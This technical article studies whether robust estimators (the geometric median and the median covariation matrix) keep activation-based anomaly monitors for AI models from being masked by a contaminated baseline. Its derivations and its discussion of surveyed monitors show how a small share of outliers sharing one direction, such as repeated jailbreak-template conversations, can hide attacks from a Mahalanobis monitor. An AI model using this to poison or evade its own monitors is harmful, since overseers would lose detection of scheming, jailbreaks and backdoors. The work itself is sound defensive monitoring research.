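# Contaminated baselines in online anomaly monitoring of AI models: do the geometric median and the median covariation matrix resist masking?

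## How does a contaminated baseline hide anomalies from a monitor?

An anomaly monitor compares each new event in a running system with a record of normal events and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Banks run such monitors on card payments, and factories run them on machine parts. For deployed AI models, they complement guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. A guard model may fail on a conversation unlike anything in its training data, while an anomaly monitor needs only examples of normal use.

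Combining a guard model with anomaly scores helps somewhat. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data, including scheming, extreme sycophancy and lying about tool calls. A guard model alone caught 39% of these failures on average, and adding two anomaly scores raised this to 45%. That gain was larger than the gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

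An anomaly monitor depends on its record of normal events, which usually comes from live data that nobody has fully checked. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a monitor for model extraction, an attack in which someone sends a service many queries to train a copy of its model. The monitor compares windows of 1,500 queries with a pool of past benign ones. It flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries, but only 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks. Both the comparison and the alarm threshold rely on the pool being benign. Attack queries in the pool make it more like an attack window, which shrinks the difference that the monitor measures.

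Statisticians have long worked on estimators that resist such contamination. Two of them, the geometric median and the median covariation matrix, can be updated one observation at a time, which suits a live monitor. The geometric median is a substitute for the mean, and the median covariation matrix is a counterpart of the covariance matrix. The problem they would have to solve is easiest to see in the ordinary mean and covariance, where a few lines of algebra show the full effect of contamination.

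### The baseline, the distance and the threshold

A monitor first turns each event into a vector x of d numbers. For traffic, these might be request rates and lengths, or a numerical embedding of the query text. A monitor inside the model reads an activation, the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input or token. Activations are long, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight language model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor built on the differences between activations at neighbouring layers.

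The baseline is the estimated centre and spread of normal data. The ordinary choice is the mean x̄ and the covariance matrix S, and both are easy to keep current on a stream. When observation n + 1 arrives, the updates are

x̄ₙ₊₁ = x̄ₙ + (xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ) / (n + 1)

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + [(xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ)(xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ₊₁)ᵀ − Sₙ] / (n + 1)

*Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026) uses such updates as the naive benchmark for its robust method. They give every observation the same weight, 1/(n + 1), however unusual it is. A point at distance r from the centre therefore shifts the mean in proportion to r and inflates the variance in its direction in proportion to r².

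The monitor then scores each new point by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄),

which measures distance from the centre in units of the data's own spread. A deviation of 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3 counts the same as a deviation of 1 where the standard deviation is 1. Equivalently, D² is the sum of d squared z-scores, one for each principal direction of the data.

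If normal data are Gaussian and the baseline is exact, D² follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal events sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. In 10 dimensions the threshold is 23.2, a margin of about 13 above the average score of a normal point. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 4,309, a margin of 213. In high dimensions the margin grows roughly as 3.3√d, because the random scatter of d squared z-scores accumulates even when nothing is wrong.

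### How outliers get into the baseline

An inlier is an observation from the normal distribution, and an outlier comes from any other source. The contamination fraction ε is the share of outliers among the observations used to compute the baseline. Theorists make different assumptions about what the source of the outliers can do.

In the mildest model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each observation comes from the normal distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. The other distribution can be anything, but it is fixed and does not depend on the sample. A steady, low rate of odd requests in API traffic roughly fits this model. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work mostly with strong contamination, a much harsher model in which an adversary inspects all n samples and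 replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. In an intermediate model, the adversary sees the sample and can add points but not delete any. Security and machine learning researchers usually call this *data poisoning*, according to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021).

In principle, an attacker gains little from seeing the data first, so keeping the baseline data secret adds little robustness. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any procedure that withstands an adversary who chooses the corruption before seeing the data can be made to withstand the corresponding adversary who looks first, by collecting a larger sample and running the procedure on a random part of it. The theorem is hard to use in a monitor, though, because the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original one, so a procedure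 that needs 10,000 observations would need on the order of 10¹⁶. That is an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower, but the paper also shows that for some tasks the sample must grow by a polynomial factor.

The failure derived below needs none of these extra powers. A random mixture is enough to produce it.

### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when outliers in the baseline distort it, causing the monitor to fail to flag them or others like them. Swamping is the opposite error, in which the distortion causes the monitor to flag inliers.

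*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates masking with five measurements of a length. The measurements are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but the fourth is recorded as 63.1. A common rule, which flags any value whose z-score exceeds 2.5, misses this error. The wrong value's z-score is only 1.79 because it raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.4. When the median and a median-based measure of spread replace the mean and standard deviation, its score is 1,277.5.

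The effect is harder to spot by eye when there are several variables. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, compared ordinary and robust Mahalanobis distances for chemical measurements on 59 Italian wines. The robust distances came from the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the centre and spread to the most tightly packed part of the data. On two of the measurements, malic acid and proline, the robust distances revealed eight outliers, while the ordinary ones suggested three mild cases. On all 13 measurements, seven wines stood out clearly by the robust distances, and the ordinary distances flagged none of them.

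Harmful outliers pull the fitted model towards themselves until it fits them well. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) notes that many people find this paradoxical because they expect outliers to stand out from a fitted model.

### Why moving the outliers further away does not expose them

Suppose that inliers follow a Gaussian distribution with centre μ and variance 1 in every direction. Each outlier is drawn independently from the same distribution, then shifted by r along a fixed direction v. Outliers make up a fraction ε of the baseline, which is large enough that we can ignore sampling noise.

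The mean moves a fraction ε of the way towards the outliers, to μ + εrv. Diakonikolas and Kane use the identity that the covariance of a mixture of two groups is the weighted average of the groups' covariances, plus ε(1 − ε) times the outer product of the gap between their means. Here the gap is rv, so the variance along v rises from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)r², while the variance in every direction perpendicular to v stays at 1.

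Apart from its ordinary scatter, an outlier now lies (1 − ε)r from the contaminated mean. Squaring this and dividing by the inflated variance gives what the shift adds to its squared distance:

(1 − ε)²r² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)r²)

Against a clean baseline the shift would add r². For small r the two are close. As r grows, the 1 in the denominator ceases to matter, r² cancels from top and bottom, and the expression levels off at

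(1 − ε)/ε.

No shift along v, however large, can add more than this. The cap is 99 at ε = 1%, 19 at 5%, and 9 at 10%.

A cap exists because dividing by the variance along v makes the squared z-scores in that direction average exactly 1 over the whole baseline. If 1% of the points account for nearly all of that average, their squared z-scores can average at most about 100.

*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) gives the one-dimensional version. When k of n values are outliers, no squared z-score can exceed (n − 1)(n − k)/(nk), which tends to (1 − ε)/ε as n grows with k/n fixed at ε. For n = 5 and k = 1, the largest possible z-score is 1.79. The misrecorded length has this z-score, and a value of 631 would have had it too.

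Chamness and Traylor found the bound in data from more than 45,000 groups of 14 disk drives, where z-scores of disk usage never exceeded 3.474. This is the maximum the formula gives for n = 14 and k = 1, though the team that supplied the data had suspected a physical limit. The maximum falls to 2.36 with two overworked disks in a group and to 1.85 with three, so each overworked disk looks healthier as their number grows. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (2006) extends the bound on the most deviant z-score to many variables.

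### What the number of dimensions does

The cap's effect depends on its size relative to the margin between the threshold and the average inlier. With 1% contamination in 10 dimensions, the cap is 99 and the margin is 13, so a monitor using the ordinary covariance still flags every outlier that is far enough away. In 10 dimensions, ε must reach about 7% before the average distant outlier falls below the threshold.

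In 4,096 dimensions the cap is still 99, but the margin is 213, so most outliers stay below the threshold no matter how far away they are. Only those with unusually large scatter in the other 4,095 directions exceed it. The table gives the result for several shifts, with r in standard deviations and the threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Shift r | Added to D², clean baseline | Outliers flagged | Added to D², 1% contaminated | Outliers flagged |
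|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11% | 49 | 4% |
| 20 | 400 | 97% | 79 | 7% |
| 30 | 900 | nearly all | 89 | 8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | all | 98 | 10% |

In the row for r = 10, even a monitor with a perfect baseline misses most outliers, because the shift adds only 100 to the sum of 4,096 squared z-scores, too little to stand out from the sum's random variation. Outliers start to become visible at about r = 15 with a clean baseline, but never do with 1% contamination. Masking is the difference between these two cases, and a robust estimator can remove at most that difference.

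In this shift model, the fraction of contamination needed to hide the average distant outlier shrinks as the dimension d grows, roughly as 0.3/√d. Contamination of 1% is enough once d is somewhat above 800, and a little under 0.5% is enough at d = 4,096.

The wine data agree closely with this arithmetic. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw set their threshold at the 97.5th percentile. In two dimensions, eight outliers among 59 wines give a cap of 6.4, which puts the average far outlier at a squared distance of about 7.4. The threshold is also about 7.4, so one would predict a few mild alarms. In 13 dimensions, seven outliers among 59 give a cap of 7.4, which puts the average far outlier at about 19.4. That is well below the threshold of 24.7, and the ordinary distances flagged none. The close match is partly luck, because the wines surely do not all deviate in one direction by the same amount.

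Lowering the threshold would help only a little. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, studied the same kind of mixture and proved that the expected gap between an outlier's squared distance and an inlier's does not depend on the dimension d, while the random spread of that gap grows as 2√d. Their limit theorem implies that the chance of an outlier scoring above an inlier falls towards one half, although they describe it as falling towards zero. With 1% contamination and 4,096 dimensions, the expected gap is at most 99 and its spread is 128, so a very distant outlier outscores a randomly chosen inlier about 78% of the time. A threshold low enough to catch most of the outliers would therefore flag a large share of normal traffic. The theorem also covers distances from the true centre and covariance, and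 in simulations with 20 outliers among 1,000 points, robust distances also lost their separation as the dimension rose from 6 to 25 to 50.

The alarm rate does not reveal the problem either. In the 4,096-dimensional case, the scores of inliers hardly change. The total alarm rate is about 1.1% of events, compared with 1% for a clean stream, and few operators would investigate such a small difference.

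### Which outliers mask themselves, and what the calculation assumes

The example depends on the outliers sharing a direction. If the same 1% were split into ten equal groups, each with its own direction, the cap for each group would be (1 − ε/10)/(ε/10), or 999, far above the margin. A lone outlier in a baseline of a million points has a cap of nearly a million. Outliers that scatter widely in every direction, with no common shift, can reach an average score of d/ε and are conspicuous. Diakonikolas and Kane speak of a "conspiracy" of outliers, since only those that err in the same direction can move an estimate far. A shared direction is quite plausible in a monitor, because a single attack template, or one automated client that repeats the same odd task, would tend to push activations the same way.

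Swamping needs a different arrangement of outliers. In the shift example, inliers are almost unaffected because the wider baseline makes them look only slightly more normal. If the 1% of outliers instead all sit exactly at the centre, the estimated variance shrinks by 1% in every direction and all inlier scores grow by about 1%. This would be unnoticeable in 10 dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it raises the average inlier score by 41 and the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%.

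The calculation assumes that clean data have equal variance in every direction, that inliers and outliers have the same spread, and that data are unlimited. Assuming equal variance in every direction does not restrict the result, because rescaling the axes leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. If the clean variances differ, r is the shift in standard deviations along v. The geometric median lacks this invariance, so the shape of the clean data will matter for it. The assumption of equal spread does restrict the result, as the scattered outliers above show, and so does the assumption of unlimited data. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions cannot be inverted until the baseline holds more than 4,096 observations, and its estimation error still distorts the distances well beyond that number.

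Partly for that reason, some monitors keep only the variance of each coordinate and ignore correlations within a layer. Min and colleagues do this with a baseline of 200 examples that they assume are clean. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cap for such a monitor depends on how the shift is spread across them. At 1% contamination, the cap is still 99 if the shift lies along a single coordinate. If the shift is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, no single variance grows much, so the cap rises to about 405,000 and masking almost disappears.

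The cancellation behind the cap comes from the update rule, which lets a point's influence on the mean and covariance grow without limit as its distance increases. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of zero, meaning an arbitrarily small fraction of bad data can move it any distance. If a distant point had no more influence than a near one, the variance along v would stop growing with r² while the outlier's own deviation kept growing, so the monitor would detect a sufficiently large shift.

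## Where do present monitors of model activations get their baselines?

The monitors described here compute a mean and some form of covariance once, from data labelled safe. None uses the geometric median or the median covariation matrix, and none updates its baseline automatically from live traffic. Contamination is a greater risk in deployment than in laboratory tests, where there is little opportunity for it. In deployment, a fixed baseline raises false alarms whenever legitimate use changes, and the obvious remedy, adding recent data, can contaminate the baseline.

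Two of these monitors appeared earlier: Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, which Min and colleagues build on differences between layers, and the anomaly scores that Feng and colleagues combine with a guard model. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) use a Mahalanobis detector as a benchmark for their own methods. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) try many detectors on models they trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts.

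| Monitor | Features | Centre and spread | Baseline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Differences between neighbouring layers, last prompt token | Mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, then a covariance matrix of layer scores | 200 ordinary prompts |
| Feng and colleagues | Final layer of the guard model, last token | Mean and full covariance | Safe part of 85,164 conversations |
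| Chen and colleagues (benchmark detector) | One middle-to-late layer, last token of the response | Mean and full covariance, slightly regularised | About 165,000 safe responses |
| Johnston and colleagues (Mahalanobis version) | Several layers | Mean and covariance of each layer | Easy questions with correct answers |

### Fitting the baseline

The detector of Min and colleagues has the most steps. It runs once per request, after the model has processed the prompt and before it has produced any output. For each layer ℓ, it takes the difference δ between the last token's activations at that layer and the next, standardises every coordinate, and computes the length of the result:

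s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Dividing by σ gives a large weight to coordinates that hardly vary in normal use, and Min and colleagues find the clearest signs of misbehaviour in those coordinates. This step reduces thousands of coordinates to one score per layer, for a total of 28 to 48 scores depending on the model. The detector then turns each score into a z-score and combines the z-scores in a Mahalanobis distance across layers.

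Two hundred examples are few for estimating even a 48-by-48 covariance matrix, so the last step uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the sample covariance towards a matrix with equal variances and no correlations. Chen and colleagues make a similar but smaller adjustment by adding a tiny constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. Both techniques deal with sampling error but offer little protection against contamination, because outliers still enter the sample covariance with full weight.

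Using so few layer scores does make masking harder, though. In the shift example from the previous section, with 32 layers and the 10% false-alarm rate that Min and colleagues aim for, about 8% of the baseline (16 of the 200 examples) would have to share one direction before the average distant outlier's score dropped to the threshold. With a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions and the same false-alarm rate, under 1% is enough. This comparison assumes that the shift is spread over many coordinates, so that the scaling in the first step does not mask it.

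Chen and colleagues' own methods use a different kind of baseline. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation through a small number of active features, first maps the data to 16,384 features. K-means clustering then divides the safe data into 50 to 200 groups. One of the two methods scores a new input by its distance from the mean of the nearest group, counting only the features that are most often active. Clustering could give contamination another way to affect the baseline. K-means tends to place a centre on any dense group far from the rest, so a repeated attack in the safe data might get its own centre and score as normal. This is a prediction based on how k-means works, not an experimental result.

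### Who decides that the data are clean

Min and colleagues assume that their baseline is uncontaminated. Their 200 examples are ordinary instruction-following prompts from a public dataset, so the assumption is reasonable. It would be harder to defend for a sample of a service's own traffic, which their method needs because they also found that a generic set of prompts does not work as a baseline for email or coding assistants.

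Chen and colleagues rely on other people's labels for their safe set, which combines general material, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises, with the benign items from two safety benchmarks and the model's own correct refusals of adversarial attacks. Feng and colleagues had a language model write responses with varying levels of harmful intent, and a second model scored the actual harm. The safe conversations in their baseline are those the second model rated as safe.

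Feng and colleagues also used a language model to check sampled training conversations for each failure they meant to test. It usually flagged fewer than 1%, and they attributed most of these matches to judge errors. This is good evidence that the test failures were new to the guard model, which was what they wanted to establish, but weaker evidence that a baseline is clean enough for a Mahalanobis distance. In 4,096 dimensions, outliers that share a direction can escape detection when they make up a little under 0.5% of the baseline. A judge that is wrong nearly 1% of the time cannot distinguish that much contamination from none.

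### Detection with a clean baseline

Detection rates from these experiments show roughly the most that a robust estimator could restore after contamination.

Chen and colleagues tested requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. On five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input) was between 0.84 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. With a threshold that flags 5% of safe responses, it caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones on these models and 26% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A simple linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96% across all six models, so detection was considerably worse without such examples.

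The plain Mahalanobis detector performed nearly as well as the two newer methods that Chen and colleagues propose. Its AUROC averaged 0.893 on the five larger models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for theirs. They chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies, so an operator who has none would probably get somewhat worse results with any of the methods.

Feng and colleagues set a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Average detection was 39% for the guard model alone and 45% with anomaly scores, but these averages include a test set of familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the guard model catches. On the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, the guard model alone caught 31%, and adding the Mahalanobis score raised this to 38%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46% to 65%, and scheming, where it rose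 from 37% to 48%. Detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Adding the Mahalanobis score helped more than adding perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, on five of the six models tested.

The main results of Min and colleagues look much stronger. Their detector flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, and every prompt injection that carried a text instruction. It also cut the success rate of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in training and set off by a trigger, to about 1% on three of four models. But its false-alarm rate was far higher too, at 12% to 22% against a target of 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this excess to the small baseline. The detector withholds the model's answer when it raises an alarm, so on a service with a million legitimate requests a day, a 15% false-alarm rate would block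 150,000 of them. The 1% rate used by Feng and colleagues would flag 10,000.

Johnston and colleagues built the hardest test of the four. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The baseline used only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the names that triggered correct answers. The test used the hardest quarter and other names. A good detector had to treat new names and harder questions as normal and still flag answers that followed the faulty rule.

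The results depended heavily on the task. A Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and arithmetic questions were generally much easier than the rest. On Llama, detectors averaged only 0.53 on sentiment questions and 0.49 on questions about city populations, although the model had clearly learned both ways of answering. EleutherAI, the research group where two of the three authors work, calls the results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The baseline was clean by construction, so masking did not contribute to these failures and a robust estimator would not have prevented them.

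Changing the scoring formula made little difference either. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares how densely points are packed around each input, and at 0.99 with those of one that counts sparse-autoencoder features never active in the baseline. Replacing the mean and covariance with robust counterparts would probably also change little as long as the baseline is clean.

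### What "online" and "offline" mean for quirky models

Johnston and colleagues call a detector "online" if it learns from trusted data alone, and "offline" if it also receives the unlabelled test data, normal and anomalous together, before scoring it. The names reflect the intended use, since "online" detectors have to catch an anomaly the first time it happens, while "offline" ones can learn from cases that have already accumulated. In statistics, an online estimator updates with each observation, but both kinds of detector here fit once to a fixed batch.

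The best "offline" detector uses the same inflated variance that causes masking to find outliers. It rescales the test data with the trusted covariance matrix, so that normal data would have variance 1 in every direction, and then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. In the earlier shift example, outliers that make up 1% of the data and lie 30 standard deviations away raise the variance along their shared direction to about 9.9. With a trusted baseline for comparison and ample data, this inflation reveals the outliers. The detector's score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

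This score averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance computed from trusted data alone. Unlabelled data did not always help. One method fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then repeatedly reassigns the test points between them. It averaged only 0.78 on Mistral, although Johnston and colleagues do not report its results for every task.

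The experiment supports keeping a small, carefully checked sample alongside any baseline that learns from traffic. It does not compare clean and contaminated baselines, because every "offline" detector starts from a separate fit to trusted data and the mixture only supplements it. Anomalies are also common in the test data, while in live traffic they would presumably be rare.

### Why a fixed baseline does not stay fixed

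A detector that has learned one kind of normal use treats other kinds as suspicious. Chen and colleagues measured this by testing on two harmless datasets absent from the baseline, one of everyday reasoning questions and one of ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe responses, their cluster-based method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones, depending on the model. When the new data counted as normal, the method's AUROC fell as low as 0.27, which means that anomalies usually scored lower than normal inputs.

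Their remedy uses labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data to rescale the scores separately within each cluster, leaving the baseline unchanged. False alarms on the new harmless data then drop to 4% or less. This works because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fall into different clusters. However, it requires labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, which anomaly monitors are meant not to need.

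Feng and colleagues used the more common remedy of extending the baseline. They translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the guard model combined with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline data, that rate fell to 7.6%, while the average detection rate for unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing masking in an activation monitor, although the purpose was the opposite. Adding a few members of a distinctive group to the detector's training data made the group almost disappear from the alarms. If the training data have the same mix of safe and unsafe conversations as the matching test sets, the baseline held about 62,000 safe conversations, and the 20 additions made up roughly 0.03% of it. The fitting procedure doesn't depend on whether the additions are harmless, so 20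 conversations built on one jailbreak template would probably have hidden that template just as well. The unchanged average suggests that the overall detection rate would have given little warning. Feng and colleagues recommend such additions only after someone has verified that they are benign, and an automatic update would skip that check.

The effect is also larger than the Gaussian calculation predicts. With 0.03% contamination, a shared shift can still add up to about 3,100 to the score. If the data were Gaussian, the threshold for activations of this length would be only about 200 above the average normal score, so a distant group should have remained detectable. One plausible explanation is that real activations scatter much more widely than Gaussian data, which raises the threshold. The combined score also includes the guard model's output, so the calculation does not apply exactly.

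A monitor can avoid false alarms on a new language. Ganguly et al. (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, trained a guardrail only on safe English text and report that it transfers to more than 14 languages without retraining. A monitor that generalises this well would need fewer additions to its baseline, leaving fewer opportunities for contamination.

Choosing prompts carefully does not always keep a baseline clean. In two of the 56 backdoor experiments by Min and colleagues, the compromised model showed the planted behaviour even on prompts without the trigger, so the activations from harmless calibration prompts already contained the anomaly. In these two cases, about 77% of attacks succeeded despite the monitor, and even the best single layer separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of only 0.67. Min and colleagues leave both cases out of their main averages because the monitor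 relies on the backdoor staying dormant on clean prompts. Including them raises the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama-3-8B, and from 1.3% to 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. A robust estimator could help here only if the planted behaviour affected a minority of the calibration prompts.

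## How are the geometric median and the median covariation matrix computed on a stream?

An outlier affects the mean and covariance more the further away it lies. The geometric median and the median covariation matrix (MCM) remove that dependence by minimising distances, whereas the mean and covariance minimise squared distances. Minimising distances also leads to update rules that need only the newest observation and the current estimates.

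### Why removing the square limits each point's pull

The mean is the point h that minimises the average squared distance to the data, E‖X − h‖². The geometric median m minimises the average distance itself:

m = argmin over h of E[‖X − h‖ − ‖X‖]

Subtracting ‖X‖ does not change which h minimizes the expression, because that term does not contain h. It keeps the expression finite even when the data have such heavy tails that no mean exists. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

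The negative gradient of the loss gives the pull that a data point x exerts on a candidate centre h. If the loss uses squared distance, the pull is 2(x − h), which is proportional to the distance. If it uses unsquared distance, the pull is (x − h)/‖x − h‖, a vector of length 1 pointing from h to x. A point 500 units away then pulls no harder than one 5 units away, and the geometric median lies where all these unit vectors cancel. *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces* (Cardot, Cénac and Zitt, 2011) shows that, as a result, a tiny fraction of outliers moves the median by at most a constant times that fraction, wherever the outliers lie.

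The covariance matrix is also a mean. It averages the matrices (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, one for each data point, where μ is the mean of the data. It therefore minimises the average squared Frobenius distance to them. (The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni (2016), in *Fast Estimation of the Median Covariation Matrix*, obtain the MCM by dropping the square here too:

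V = argmin over M of E[‖(X − m)(X − m)ᵀ − M‖_F − ‖(X − m)(X − m)ᵀ‖_F]

The median covariation matrix (MCM) is a geometric median in the space of d × d matrices. A point at distance r contributes a matrix of norm r², but its pull on the MCM still has norm 1.

Both estimators depend on how the data are scaled. Rotating the data, or multiplying every coordinate by the same factor, transforms the estimates in the same way. Rescaling a single coordinate does not, because a coordinate with a very large variance dominates every distance. Guillot and colleagues therefore standardise each variable by its median and a median-based measure of spread before analysing real data.

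Neither estimator has a closed formula. The classical way to compute the geometric median of a stored dataset is the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted mean,

m ← Σ (xₖ / ‖xₖ − m‖) / Σ (1 / ‖xₖ − m‖),

until m stops moving. A point 500 units from the current estimate gets a hundredth of the weight of a point 5 units away. The same iteration works for the MCM, with matrices in place of points. It needs the whole dataset at every pass, though, and has to run again whenever new data arrive.

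### One observation, one short step

Cardot, Cénac and Zitt replace the repeated passes with stochastic gradient descent, which follows the pull of one observation at a time. When observation n + 1 arrives, the estimate moves towards it by a length γₙ₊₁ chosen in advance:

mₙ₊₁ = mₙ + γₙ₊₁ (xₙ₊₁ − mₙ) / ‖xₙ₊₁ − mₙ‖

The new point determines only the direction of the step. The length of the nth step is γₙ = c/n^α, where c is a constant and α is between 1/2 and 1, usually 2/3 or 3/4. These lengths add up to infinity, so the estimate can reach the median from any starting point. Their squares have a finite sum, so the random movement dies out.

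That movement dies out slowly, and a second line speeds up convergence by averaging all past values:

m̄ₙ₊₁ = m̄ₙ + (mₙ₊₁ − m̄ₙ) / (n + 2)

The monitor uses m̄ as its centre. The squared error of mₙ falls as 1/n^α, while that of m̄ₙ falls as 1/n. The value of 1/n^α is about 32 times that of 1/n after a million observations with α = 3/4.

The MCM updates work in the same way. The monitor subtracts the current centre from the new point, forms the matrix Y = (xₙ₊₁ − m̄ₙ)(xₙ₊₁ − m̄ₙ)ᵀ, and takes a step of fixed length towards it:

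Vₙ₊₁ = Vₙ + γₙ₊₁ (Y − Vₙ) / ‖Y − Vₙ‖_F

V̄ₙ₊₁ = V̄ₙ + (Vₙ₊₁ − V̄ₙ) / (n + 2)

Implementers should copy these updates from the main text of Guillot and colleagues, because the appendix has a minus sign in the averaging step for the median, which would move the average away from the estimates it is meant to summarise.

The matrix step overshoots Y if γₙ₊₁ is larger than ‖Y − Vₙ‖_F, and the result may then have a negative eigenvalue, which would mean a negative variance in some direction. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni prevent this by capping the step at ‖Y − Vₙ‖_F. Guillot and colleagues' published updates omit the cap, but adding it takes almost no extra computation because the algorithm already computes that norm.

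### A worked update with an extreme outlier

Suppose that after 99 observations in two dimensions, the ordinary and robust centres are all at (0, 0) and all the spread matrices equal the identity. Observation 100 is an outlier at (300, 400), which is 500 units from the centres in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni use c = 2 and α = 3/4 in their simulations, which makes the step length 2/100^0.75, or about 0.063.

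| After observation 100 | Ordinary estimate | Robust, before averaging | Robust, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | (3, 4) | (0.038, 0.051) | (0.0004, 0.0005) |
| Spread along the outlier's direction | 2,476 | 1.063 | 1.0006 |

If the outlier were ten times as far away, the mean would move to (30, 40) and the variance would rise to about 247,500. The robust estimates would stay the same to the precision shown.

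The outlier's scores differ just as much. Its squared distance is 99 when measured against the updated ordinary baseline, which is the maximum derived earlier for 1% contamination. It is about 250,000 when measured against the averaged robust estimates, if we treat the MCM as a covariance matrix for now.

The last column somewhat understates the outlier's effect, because mₙ stays displaced for a while after the step and each displaced value enters the average. If the normal data are standard Gaussian, the total effect on m̄ after N observations is about 1.6/N, once N is large enough for mₙ to have recovered. The effect on the mean is 500/N, roughly 300 times as much.

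The example also leaves out a practical difficulty, choosing c. This constant has the units of the data, and Cardot and colleagues found that, when estimating the median, good values of c start at about the average distance from a data point to the median. In their three-dimensional simulation, that distance was 2.7, and any c from 5 to 50 gave a typical error of 0.06 after 2,000 observations, compared with 0.35 for c = 0.2. For television-viewing records with 86,400 coordinates, they used c = 400.

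Activations with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 lie about 64 units from their centre, and their matrices Y lie about 4,096 units from the MCM. With c = 2, the matrix steps would be far too short. A linear approximation suggests that a million observations would remove only about 6% of the error in the starting matrix. Setting c near 4,096 for the matrix and near 64 for the median would avoid this. Guillot and colleagues note that the two updates can use different step lengths.

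### Why the MCM is not yet a covariance matrix

The MCM understates variances. *Median and median covariance matrix estimation with STARRS*, a guide to the software by Giorgi, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, gives two examples that use 1,000 Gaussian observations in four dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. The diagonal entries of the resulting matrices lie between 0.60 and 0.68. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension, where the MCM is the median of the squared deviations. For a Gaussian with variance 1, that median is 0.455, while the mean is 1. The median is lower because squared deviations include many small values and a few large ones.

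The MCM underestimates large variances by a larger factor than small ones, so a monitor can't correct it by multiplying by a single constant. A big deviation in a dominant direction puts Y far from V, which reduces that point's weight, while a big deviation in a minor direction barely changes the distance. When one direction holds nearly all the variance, its MCM eigenvalue approaches 0.455 times the true variance. With equal variances in 4,096 directions, the shrinkage is only about 0.05%. How much the correction matters therefore depends on how unevenly activations vary across directions.

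David Kraus and Victor Panaretos proved in 2012 that the MCM and the covariance matrix have the same eigenvectors when the distribution has finite variance and stays the same if any single principal coordinate changes sign, as it does for Gaussian data. Symmetry about the centre is not enough, because x − m and −(x − m) produce the same matrix Y.

### Recovering the eigenvalues by simulation

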